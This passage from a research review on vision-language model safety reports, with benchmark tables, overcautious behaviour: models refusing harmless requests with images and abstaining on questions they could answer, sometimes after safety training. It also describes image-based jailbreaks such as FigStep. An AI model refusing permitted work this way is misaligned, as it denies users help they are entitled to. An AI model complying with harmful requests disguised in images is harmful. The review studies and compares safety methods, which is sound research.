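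Models can refuse harmful pictures even when they have few or no detectable visual safety neurons. Gemma 4 refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures in the visual search, yet none of its neurons passed the test. Its response to images may depend on many neurons whose individual effects are too small to detect. GLM-4.1V also had no visual safety neurons, but it refused only about 6% of the pictures, so there was little refusal to trace to particular neurons.

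Li and colleagues also argue that about five directions in the hidden states capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. The evidence for five is weak, because removing five text directions from Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusal by only 5 points, much less than the effect of the text neurons. Those directions probably captured only a small part of text safety.

### Newer models with and without images

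The same study measured how often each model refused. The table shows six of the ten.

| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, blank image | Harmful request, harmful image | Neutral request, harmful image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 57.8% |
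| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 10.4% |

None of these models comes close to LLaVA's increase in unsafe replies, from 2% to 62%. Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so the test may not measure how images affect borderline requests. Even so, adding an image does not necessarily disable a model's refusals.

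The last column shows a different weakness in several models, which refuse harmful text but often comply when the harm is only in the picture. InternVL3.5 8B refused 58% of the time when shown ordinary harmful pictures, but 89% of the time when the picture contained the harmful request as written words, probably because reading the words triggers the text safeguard.

An image can also make a model too cautious. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Refusal rates rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. On plainly neutral requests, the increase was at most 2 percentage points in three of the four models.

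This looks like the threshold shift described for LLaVA's text replies, but towards refusal. The blank image also lowered harmful compliance by 5 to 18 points, which is consistent with a lower threshold for refusing. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL 8B behaved like the commercial ones, three others showed no increase in refusals and two refused less often. Length does not explain the increase in Qwen3-VL 8B, because adding neutral text with as many tokens as the image did not increase refusals.

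Zhang and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show which hidden states changed. But they varied only whether an image was attached, so the results are good evidence that the image caused the extra refusals. The claim that images always make requests look safer therefore cannot be true of all models. Safety training that includes many harmful pictures might teach a model to treat any image as a warning sign, though the study did not test this explanation.

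### Abstaining from questions the model can answer

Models also decline to answer for reasons other than harm. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates safety-based refusals from evidence-based ones, in which the image does not contain enough information to answer. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) is easy to misread without this distinction, because its "safety-constrained" condition instructs models to abstain when the answer is uncertain or not visible, and its questions are ordinary ones about pictures.

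The tests covered Qwen3-VL 8B, LLaVA-1.6 7B and Phi-3-Vision, using 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. On VQAv2, the instruction raised Qwen3-VL's abstention rate from 0% to 32%. Under the default instruction, the model had correctly answered many of the questions it now declined. LLaVA's rate rose only to 13%.

To see whether the model still used the picture when it abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty damaged the image and measured the change in the score of the first word of the reply at each layer $l$:

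$$V_l=z_l^{\text{clean}}-z_l^{\text{corrupt}}.$$

A large $V_l$ means that the word depends on the image. $V_l$ stayed well above zero for abstentions, so the image still affected what the model wrote. This does not show that the model still held the right answer. When a model abstains, the first word is presumably part of the abstention, and an image can influence the decision to abstain without supplying an answer.

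Their intervention provides more direct evidence. They identified a pattern in the hidden states that distinguished abstentions from answers, then weakened it. The results below are for Qwen3-VL, all with the cautious instruction in place.

| Benchmark | Correct | Abstained | Incorrect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VQAv2 | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
| GQA | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| POPE | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |

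On VQAv2, correct answers rose by 18 points and incorrect answers by 5, so the model evidently had useful visual information about many of the questions it had declined out of caution.

On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and incorrect ones by 30, about what random guessing would produce on yes/no questions, so this result does not support the same conclusion. The original abstentions there may often have been sensible. But Phi-3-Vision's correct answers on POPE rose from 55% to 85% and its incorrect ones fell, so the value of abstaining seems to depend on the model as well as the questions.

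### Where visual training acts

If visual training mainly changed the layers that handle refusal, that could help explain why refusals weaken. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, located the most important changes in the middle of the network. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 7B's 32-layer backbone, together with the projector, gave 98.9% of the average performance of full training. Training the other layers instead gave 93.7%, even though there were more of them.

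The text safety neurons in the newer models were also concentrated in the middle layers, so visual training may interfere with them. This link is speculative, because Palacios and colleagues did not measure refusal and the neuron study did not include LLaVA. The correction by Liu and colleagues worked best when applied to the whole network. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, it left 4.3% of replies unsafe when applied to all 32 layers, compared with 16.9% for layers 5 to 24 alone.

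Palacios and colleagues also found that visual training makes the hidden states for a picture and its caption more alike in the middle layers. This is compatible with the shift account, because a model can represent a photographed knife much like the word "knife" without responding to both with the same caution. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) suggests that the hidden states for images and text remain too far apart in the layers where the safeguard becomes active. It proposes using related text during training to guide the hidden states of images.

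### Erased or not triggered

One can divide a rise in harmful compliance into a part caused by changed weights and a part caused by the image. Let $C_L$ be the harmful compliance rate of the original language model and $C_V$ that of the vision-language model. Then

$$C_V(\text{image})-C_L(\text{text})=\big[C_V(\text{text})-C_L(\text{text})\big]+\big[C_V(\text{image})-C_V(\text{text})\big].$$

The first bracket measures how much visual training has erased or weakened the safeguard on text, and the second measures how often the safeguard works on text but does not take effect with an image. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the first is 3 points on AdvBench and 17 on the unsafe half of XSTest, based on Zong and colleagues' text-only tests. The second is about 60 points on VLSafe and 9 on the jailbreak prompts, based on Liu and colleagues' results. These figures cannot be added together because the prompts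 and scoring methods differ. They suggest that both problems exist and that failure to trigger the safeguard can account for most of the failures on simple harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues call the text-only version of LLaVA the "backbone", but visual training had already changed its weights. Their experiment therefore measures only the effect of adding an image. It does not show whether Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built from, would have refused more often.

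The two causes may also interact. Visual training could weaken a model's tendency to refuse so that it still refuses text-only requests but complies when an image causes even a small shift. In the simplified example, if the text score fell from 2 to 1.2, the model would still refuse without an image, but a shift of −0.3 from an image would then be enough to prevent a refusal. A text-only test would not detect this partial erasure.

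A cleaner test would train a projector for a safety-tuned language model while keeping the language model's weights frozen. If the model then refused harmful requests in text but complied when an image was present, training could not have erased the safeguard. Repeating the test with the weights unfrozen would show how much further training adds to this difference. Researchers could then apply a correction computed only from harmless requests to both versions and measure over-refusal as well as harmful compliance. The results would help to show whether the original safeguard was still there to recover.

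## Adding safety examples to multimodal training, and what it costs

Developers can counter the loss of refusals by training on safety examples that include images. In most experiments, this sharply reduces compliance with harmful requests, often with little change in accuracy. The usual drawback is that the model refuses more harmless requests, which ordinary accuracy tests can miss.

### The options

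A developer can mix safety examples into visual instruction tuning or fine-tune the finished model on them. Zong and colleagues did both with VLGuard. Fine-tuning the finished model avoids repeating the long training run but may overwrite what the model has just learned.

Preference training can also do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Its loss is

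$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $x$ is the request with its image, $y_c$ the preferred reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The loss falls as $\pi$ favours the preferred reply more strongly than $\pi_0$ did. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_0$.

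Merging needs no further training. The developer takes one model tuned for safety and one tuned for visual tasks, and averages their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{task}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, a weight that is 0.50 in the safe model and 0.20 in the task model becomes 0.32. The two models need the same architecture, and averaging is more likely to work if both were trained from the same starting model, because their corresponding weights then still have similar functions.

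### How safety changed during visual training

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, compared all of these options. They first trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on images with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, after removing every example that a text or image classifier had flagged as unsafe. They tested the model every 400 steps.

Harmful compliance on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4% during training, and it reached 96.2% on three tests with images. The refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, while average accuracy on seven text tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and languages stayed at 51.4%. Filtering the data therefore did not prevent the loss of refusals. The researchers did not train the same backbone on unfiltered data, so it is unclear how much the filtering helped.

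The 96% figure probably depends on the test set-up. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies, and four publicly available vision-language models also scored above 90% with it. Using the same judge, another group found 15.6% for InternVL2.5 8B on MM-SafetyBench, one of the three tests. Differences within the study are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

After the same visual training, Vicuna v1.5 7B went from 11.6% to 58.7% on text and reached 97.3% with images. So Llama 2-Chat's heavier safety training gave the finished model little extra protection, although the two backbones also started at similar rates on these tests.

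Vicuna's refusals of safe XSTest prompts barely fell, from 27.3% to 25.3%, so the higher refusal threshold that seemed to explain LLaVA's behaviour on XSTest cannot easily explain a fivefold rise in harmful compliance here. Harmful compliance may have changed so much more than safe refusals because WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, dominates the text average, and a model can become easier to fool with disguised requests without becoming more permissive towards plain ones.

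### Safety examples and preferences compared

Lee and colleagues added VLGuard to the visual training of Llama 2-Chat in one experiment and trained the model on VLGuard after visual training in another. For preference training they switched to Tülu 2, which has the same architecture but no earlier safety preference training that could confound the result. "Image accuracy" is the reported average of three benchmarks.

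| Model | Harmful compliance, text | Harmful compliance, images | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Image accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2-Chat after visual training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3 |
| Tülu 2 after visual training | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3 |
| Text-only preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4 |
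| Preferences with images | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3 |

Adding VLGuard's safety examples to training nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests that included images, with almost no measured downside, but it helped much less against adversarial text. The compliance rate was zero on FigStep, which writes a harmful request into the picture, but 39.5% on SIUO, which combines a harmless picture and a harmless request that are dangerous together.

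Training on VLGuard afterwards made the model safe on nearly every test, but it then refused almost three quarters of the safe XSTest prompts. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from MME, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. Guessing would get about half of MME's yes/no questions right, so the model must mostly have refused or answered in another form. Its scores on the other two benchmarks fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points, which counts against the researchers' suggestion that it had forgotten its visual training.

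They describe this stage as training on VLGuard alone, without the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues had needed to limit over-refusal. The poor result is therefore stronger evidence against training on safety data alone than against training on it afterwards.

Text-only preference data barely improved safety on prompts with images, just as text-only safety examples had failed to help in Zong and colleagues' study. Preference data that included images helped much more, but nearly tripled the refusal rate on safe prompts.

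### Protecting the layers involved in refusal

Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 of the language model as important for refusals. To see how visual training changed these layers, Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to Llama 2-Chat before and after the training and compared the hidden states. Cosine similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers.

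That pattern alone does not show that layers 6 to 14 are responsible, since the deeper layers changed more. The researchers therefore froze different groups of layers during visual training.

| Frozen layers | Harmful compliance, text | Harmful compliance, images | Image accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3 |

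Only freezing layers 6 to 14 made the model safer. The fully trained model should be the same as in the main experiment, but its rate on text there was 54.4%, so something in the testing differed. Still, the 17-point improvement is much larger than this discrepancy.

Freezing these layers did not reduce accuracy, which is surprising because Palacios and colleagues found the most useful visual changes in nearly the same layers. However, they also found that training the other layers gave most of the benefit, which may be enough to maintain accuracy on three multiple-choice tests.

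Compliance with harmful requests that included an image stayed above 90%, so preserving part of the text safeguard gave little protection against them. This fits the evidence that an image can stop a model from refusing a request that it would refuse in text.

The researchers also argue that safety training and visual training conflict. Their evidence is that further training on visual chats barely changed the model's hidden states on harmful questions, while training on VLGuard changed them considerably. But this difference doesn't necessarily show a conflict, because a model that now refuses those questions must have different hidden states from one that still answers them. The version with VLGuard mixed in also kept its accuracy.

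### Merging a safe model with a capable one

Lee and colleagues merged the over-cautious model trained on VLGuard with one trained further on about 46,000 visual chats. Both started from the same vision-language model. They tried different values of $\alpha$ and chose 0.4, which gave the best average of image accuracy and safety, where safety is 100% minus the mean harmful compliance rate.

The merged model complied with 0.3% of harmful text requests and 0.7% of those with images. Its image accuracy was 61.6, less than 3 points below the model without safety training. Two other, more elaborate merging methods gave similar results.

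The score used to choose $\alpha$ did not include over-refusal. The researchers report an XSTest result for a merge based on Vicuna, but not for the merged Llama 2 model. The Vicuna merge refused 31.1% of the safe prompts, compared with 92.8% for the VLGuard-trained model and 25.3% before safety training. But image accuracy fell from 61.1 to 49.4, so the merge repaired only part of the accuracy loss.

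The results are also somewhat biased toward merging because the researchers chose $\alpha$ on the same benchmarks they used for the final comparison. Training on VLGuard and the visual chats together would have been a fairer baseline.

This success is consistent with the failed merges by Choi and colleagues, who tried to restore instruction following by merging a vision-language model with a text-only one. Their models were separated by much more training than the models merged here, which were only a short fine-tuning run apart.

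### Explaining the danger instead of apologising

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, attributed much of the performance lost after training on VLGuard to the wording of its refusals. Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 51.0% to 41.6% after this training. Most of the failed answers the researchers examined began with "I'm sorry".

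MSSBench pairs the same instruction with pictures that make it safe or unsafe. The VLGuard-trained model refused 17.6% of the safe instructions when they were given as plain text, 32.6% with the matching picture and 42.2% with a white image. It had apparently learned to treat an image as a reason to refuse. A text-only test such as XSTest would miss part of this effect.

To fix it, the researchers kept VLGuard's unsafe inputs but had a larger model write new answers that explained the danger before giving a safe response. On MSSBench's safe situations, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 64% with the original answers to 91% with the new ones. The model also became less cautious in unsafe situations, where its accuracy fell from 62% to 23%.

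The researchers' own dataset, Multi-Image Safety, extends this approach to pairs of images. For example, images of a camera and a bedroom are harmless separately but can suggest secret filming when a request links them. Each of the 4,000 training answers names the objects, works through the risk and ends with a safe response. The researchers added 500 ordinary examples and called the method MIRage.

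| InternVL2.5 8B | Before | After MIRage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful compliance, Multi-Image Safety (hard cases) | 84.5% | 0.2% |
| Harmful compliance, FigStep | 38.8% | 0.6% |
| Harmful compliance, MM-SafetyBench | 15.6% | 0.5% |
| MSSBench, unsafe situations handled correctly | 3.0% | 40.0% |
| MSSBench, safe situations handled correctly | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| MOSSBench, harmless requests refused | 5.7% | 20.3% |
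| Average accuracy, five general benchmarks | 60.5% | 61.3% |

The researchers generated the first test in much the same way as the training data, so its near-zero rate is weaker evidence than the results on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. In another experiment, a model trained without privacy or self-harm examples was still safer on both subjects.

About two thirds of the 0.83-point accuracy gain comes from MuirBench, which consists of questions about several images, the format MIRage trains on. Without the 500 ordinary examples, average accuracy was 60.53%, almost the same as before training. The safety examples therefore did no measurable harm to accuracy, and the ordinary examples seem to account for most of the gain. Replacing the reasoned answers with ones containing "I'm sorry" lowered the average to 59.9%, which supports the idea that training on short apologies harms accuracy.

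MIRage preserved accuracy on these benchmarks but more than tripled the refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests with images that tend to provoke refusals. VLGuard's refusal rate was far higher, at 87.3%, so MIRage greatly reduced this side effect of safety training but did not eliminate it. Ding and colleagues' claim in their abstract that the method preserves general capabilities "without any trade-offs" is therefore fair only for accuracy on these benchmarks.

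### How many ordinary examples to add

HoliSafe is a dataset of harmful and harmless combinations of images and text. To test the effect of the training mix, its developers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on 10,215 HoliSafe examples and varied the number of ordinary examples from LLaVA's own data. They also attached a small network that classifies the image as safe or as belonging to one of several unsafe categories. They detected refusals by keyword matching.

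| Ordinary examples added | Share of all training examples | Harmful compliance | Harmless requests refused |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 33% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 59% | 19.2% | 0.1% |

The developers chose to add 10,000 examples, about half of the mixture, as the best compromise. With none added, the model refused only 1% of the harmless requests, so their figures do not show that it needs this many to avoid excessive refusals. Adding 10,000 lowered over-refusal by 0.7 percentage points and raised harmful compliance by 5 points.

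HoliSafe probably needs fewer added examples because it already contains harmless ones. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) describes HoliSafe's five categories, which depend on whether the image, the text and their combination are safe. The category in which all three are safe measures over-refusal. Training on HoliSafe therefore includes requests much like the ones in this test, so 1% may be far too low an estimate for unfamiliar requests.

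The wording of the requests also predicts many of the labels. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined cases where the image and text are each safe but the combination may not be. Ranking them by the request alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.914, where 1 means that every unsafe case ranks above every safe one and 0.5 is chance. For seven of the fourteen models tested, text alone worked better than text with the image. A model could thus do well on HoliSafe by learning which phrases to refuse. On a part of MSSBench where safe and unsafe cases use identical instructions, every model scored near chance.

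General accuracy changed little in LLaVA-1.5 7B, rising from 52.3 to 52.4 on average over four benchmarks. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL models lost between 0.1 and 1.2 points on average, but some individual scores fell further. Gemma 3 27B, for example, fell from 52.6 to 47.7 on MMMU, while one of its other scores rose.

The right share of ordinary data depends on the dataset. MIRage did well with 11%. With VLGuard's rewritten answers, adding 500 ordinary examples raised InternVL2.5's average accuracy from 58.5% to 60.1%. Adding many more, to bring the ordinary share to 75%, gave an average of 59.7%. According to Ding and colleagues, the extra examples made the model less over-cautious but did not improve its general ability.

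### Threatening pictures with neutral questions

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, used no refusals or safety labels. They generated 700 ominous images based on the abstracts of AI safety papers and paired them with 4,200 neutral questions and answers, for instance about what a picture showed or what such a place was used for. The idea is that a model repeatedly exposed to threatening scenes will become more vigilant without being told what to refuse.

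| Starting model | Harmful compliance before | After threatening images | After VLGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 38.8% | 14.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.1% | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 48.5% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 68.7% | 23.8% | 24.0% |

The figures are averages over three safety tests judged by GPT-4o. The method matched VLGuard without using any refusal examples, which is surprising because other experiments found that training on harmless data tends to weaken refusals.

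The cause is less certain. The researchers did not train a model on cheerful or ordinary pictures with the same kinds of questions, so they cannot separate the effect of threatening content from the effect of learning to describe images. A model trained to describe pictures might describe the harmful list in a FigStep image instead of completing it, and a judge would count that as safe. But Yang and colleagues report that the trained models often explained the risk and offered a safer alternative, which description alone would not produce.

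They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into simpler features, to look for what had changed in Qwen2.5-VL. One feature linked to words such as "warning" and "refuse" was more active after training. Strengthening it in the original model reduced harmful compliance by 18%, and removing it from the trained model increased compliance by 14%. This supports the claim that the training made the model more cautious in general, but not the claim that the threatening content caused the change.

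General caution could also affect harmless requests. The trained models refused 1.8 to 3.5% of MM-Vet questions, which test ordinary visual tasks, compared with 9 to 13% after training on VLGuard. Yang and colleagues give no refusal rate for the models before safety training, so the claim that the method reduces over-refusal holds only relative to other safety methods. They also did not test harmless requests that look dangerous, where extra caution would be most likely to cause refusals. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by 0.39 points on MMLU and 0.45 on MMMU.

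### Whether safety came without a trade-off

The table compares the methods using the most relevant figures available for each. The tests differ, so the rows do not rank the methods.

| Method and starting model | Safety examples | Ordinary examples | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard mixed in, Llama 2-Chat 7B (Lee and colleagues) | about 3,000 | filtered LLaVA data | 96.2% → 3.1% with images | 19.6% → 21.2% on text; not measured with images | 64.3 → 64.1 |
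| Merging, Llama 2-Chat 7B (Lee and colleagues) | about 3,000 | about 46,000 chats | 96.2% → 0.7% with images | not reported | 64.3 → 61.6 |
| Merging, Vicuna v1.5 7B (Lee and colleagues) | about 3,000 | visual chats | 97.3% → 1.1% with images | 25.3% → 31.1% on text; not measured with images | 61.1 → 49.4 |
| MIRage, InternVL2.5 8B (Ding and colleagues) | 4,000 | 500 | 38.8% → 0.6% on FigStep | 5.7% → 20.3% with images | 60.5 → 61.3 |
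| HoliSafe, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 10,215 | 10,000 | 15.4% afterwards | 0.3% afterwards, on HoliSafe's own harmless requests | 52.3 → 52.4 |
| Threatening images, Qwen2.5-VL 7B (Yang and colleagues) | 4,200, none with refusals | none | 42.1% → 15.9% | 3.5% afterwards on ordinary questions; alarming-looking ones not tested | MMMU 50.6 → 50.1 |

Several methods reduced harmful compliance with almost no loss of accuracy, but none has been shown to leave over-refusal unchanged on unfamiliar harmless requests with images. Mixing VLGuard into visual training came closest. It barely changed refusals on XSTest, but XSTest contains no images, and Ding and colleagues found that VLGuard-trained models were more likely to refuse when an image was present.

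Shayegani and colleagues tested more directly whether evaluating models on familiar requests hides an increase in refusals of harmless ones. They trained models to refuse harmful requests for a marked location in an image. The models refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests from the same sources as the training data. On MOSSBench, which was new to the model, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. Safety also improved on unfamiliar data, with refusals of harmful requests on one dataset rising from 4.9% to 68.9%.

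Safety training can also make newer models refuse harmless requests. Shayegani and colleagues cite results for Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking, which refused 21% of MOSSBench's harmless requests before VLGuard training and 95% after. Training instead on a dataset whose safety answers include reasoning raised the rate to 64%, so explaining the danger does not always prevent severe over-refusal.

A convincing claim of "no trade-off" would need measurements of safety, general ability and refusals of harmless requests on the same model, with the harmless requests drawn from outside the training data. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) has a suitable design. It compares five sets of preference data on Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 and measures all three, using MOSSBench for refusals. It also averages the safety results over three training runs, which makes it easier to tell a small loss from chance.

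## Models that learn from images before instruction tuning

In most of the experiments described so far, the language model was complete before it was trained on images, and researchers measured or repaired the effects of that training. Developers can instead include images in pretraining and leave instruction and safety tuning until the end, when the examples can include both text and images. Some train a single network on text and images from the start, an approach called native multimodal pretraining. Others take a base model that has learned from text and continue its pretraining on a mixture of text and images.

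### Why the choice of backbone might matter less

Suppose a developer builds two models in this order, one from a base backbone and one from an instruct backbone. Both go through the same training on images and text, which is long enough for the instruct version to lose its earlier tuning. Both then receive the same final instruction tuning. The difference between the finished models, $S_1(I)-S_1(B)$, should be small. LLaMA and Alpaca performed about equally well after the same training on text, and Karamcheti and colleagues found no significant difference in visual accuracy between models built on Llama 2 and Vicuna.

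Learning from images first could also make refusals more reliable when a request includes an image. LLaVA's backbone had learned to refuse from text-only examples, and adding an image shifted its hidden states in a way that weakened those refusals. If a model can already process images when safety tuning begins, and the safety examples include images, training can correct for that shift directly.

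For refusal, however, this is still a prediction. Shared training should close the gap fastest for skills that the model practises constantly, such as answering questions. Harmful requests may be a tiny part of the final tuning data, so the model could keep the backbone's tendency to refuse or comply. The type of safety examples also matters. In experiments by Zong and colleagues, text-only examples gave little protection against harmful requests with images. A large amount of visual training does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests either, since harmful compliance rose in Qwen2-VL 72B.

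### How Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a family of models that learn from images before instruction tuning. The models range from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters and go through four stages of pretraining, followed by supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

| Stage | Amount of data | Weights updated | Text-only data |
|---|---|---|---|
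| Alignment | 67 billion tokens | projector only | none mentioned |
| Multimodal pretraining | about 1 trillion tokens | all | mixed in |
| Long documents and videos | about 1 trillion tokens | all | a larger share than before |
| Very long inputs | 100 billion tokens | all | mixed in |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 1.2 million examples | not specified | one third of the examples |

The team says it built every model on "Qwen3 backbones" but does not specify whether these were base or instruct versions. It also does not report what share of the pretraining data was text. If the backbones were instruct versions, all their weights were trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens between the original tuning and the new fine-tuning. That is far more than the 665,000 examples in the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, so there would be little reason to expect the original tuning to survive intact.

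Qwen3-VL's pretraining data also contains a good deal of instruction-like material, including questions about images, more than 60 million school and university exercises and, in the second trillion tokens, examples of following instructions as an agent. This is another reason to expect the two kinds of backbone to converge, but it also means that Qwen3-VL is not a pure case of learning from images before instructions.

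After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller models learn from a stronger teacher model using text alone. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, replies that follow constraints on content, format and length, and replies that match human preferences.

The team compares the largest Qwen3-VL Instruct model with Qwen3 235B Instruct-2507, a text-only model of the same size. The table gives eight of the results.

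| Text benchmark | Qwen3-VL | Text-only Qwen3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME-25 (competition maths) | 74.7 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 54.3 | 51.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 74.3 | 77.5 |
| BFCL-v3 (using software tools) | 67.7 | 70.9 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 77.4 | 79.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| MultiIF (instructions in several languages) | 76.3 | 77.5 |

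In these Instruct results, Qwen3-VL leads its text-only counterpart on only four of 15 tests of knowledge, reasoning, writing, coding and multilingual ability. Its largest deficit is 3.2 points, so the two models can fairly be described as near parity. The results are hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the model "surpasses its text-only counterpart on the majority of language benchmarks".

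The IFEval gap of 0.9 points is about five prompts out of 541, if the team used prompt-level accuracy. Choi and colleagues found a gap of 5.4 points for the 8B model, but the models and scoring conditions differ. Reinforcement learning had also rewarded Qwen3-VL for obeying the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests. The flagship's score therefore shows that a vision-language model can end up following instructions about as well as its text-only relative, but not whether learning from images did any harm that later training repaired.

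Some newer families integrate vision more closely with the language model. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that Kimi K3's developers trained its image encoder from scratch together with the language model, while Gemma 4's developers dropped the encoder and fed image patches straight into the backbone. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder, then used one in Inkling 2 Small. These choices about the encoder do not determine whether the language model started as a base model, an instruct model or a network with random weights.

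### Starting from a language model or from nothing

Developers can train a model on text and images together without starting from an existing language model. In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects performance when data is limited. They trained one version from random weights and another from InternLM2-Base, a base language model, using pairs of images and captions from the web. They measured the loss on held-out pairs and the quality of captions for unfamiliar images.

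The version trained from random weights needed more than ten times as much data to reach a comparable loss. It also wrote worse captions, even after seeing much more data. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the training captions, which are less varied and less well written than the text used to train language models.

That explanation also limits what the result shows. The version without a language model had to learn English from web captions, which no developer of a general chatbot would rely on. The tenfold difference comes mainly from giving up ordinary text pretraining, so a model trained from scratch on plenty of ordinary text might not show it. The experiment is good evidence that a pretrained language model helps when the new data consists of captions. It does not show whether a base or an instruct backbone works better, because Tian and colleagues did not try the chat version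 of InternLM2.

They also found that giving image and text tokens separate weights inside the language model let it reach the same loss with a tenth of the data. Brown and colleagues later studied a related design.

### Blanking out the images

If training on images and their accompanying text damages a model's language ability, the cause could be either the images or the text. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair received the images. For the other, they replaced every image vector with the same meaningless vector and left everything else unchanged, including the captions, the order of the examples and the length of each input.

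They did this at six sizes, using between 71 million and 3 billion parameters for each token. The full training run covered 325 billion tokens, of which 250 billion were ordinary text and 75 billion came from examples with images. They compared the losses using

$$\Delta=\frac{L_{\text{blank}}-L_{\text{image}}}{L_{\text{image}}},$$

which is positive when seeing the images lowers the loss. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ stayed between −0.095% and 0.128%, so the images made practically no difference. On the text that accompanied images, it rose from about 3% to 8% as the researchers used more computation. The models were evidently learning from the pictures, which makes the stable loss on ordinary text more informative.

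Average scores on 15 text benchmarks were also close. At the largest size, the model trained on images scored 46.33 and the one trained without them scored 45.75, and the gap was below 0.8 points at every size. Gaps on individual benchmarks were larger. The model trained on images scored 4.2 points lower on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 4.3 points higher on a test of social common sense. But its BBH score had dropped by almost 3 points between the last two checkpoints, so differences of this size on one benchmark mean little.

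Training on images may even help with some text tasks. On text-only problems about space, such as navigating a maze or planning how to stack blocks, the largest model scored 44.3 when trained with images and 39.9 when trained without them. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the gap was 2.4 points at the previous checkpoint and each condition had a single training run.

Both models in a pair spent the same share of their training on captions and other text that accompanies images. If this text is worse for language learning than ordinary text, it harms both models equally, and comparing them does not reveal the harm. The result therefore shows that the content of the images did little harm to average language performance, but leaves open whether adding images together with their accompanying text does more. Measuring the full effect requires a comparison with a model trained only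 on text.

### Adding images to a 1.7-billion-parameter model

To make that comparison, Brown and colleagues trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text, then continued training several versions of it. One version received more text, while the others received a mixture of 70% text and 30% images with captions. The additional training for each version used as much computation as training a text-only model of that size on 330 billion tokens.

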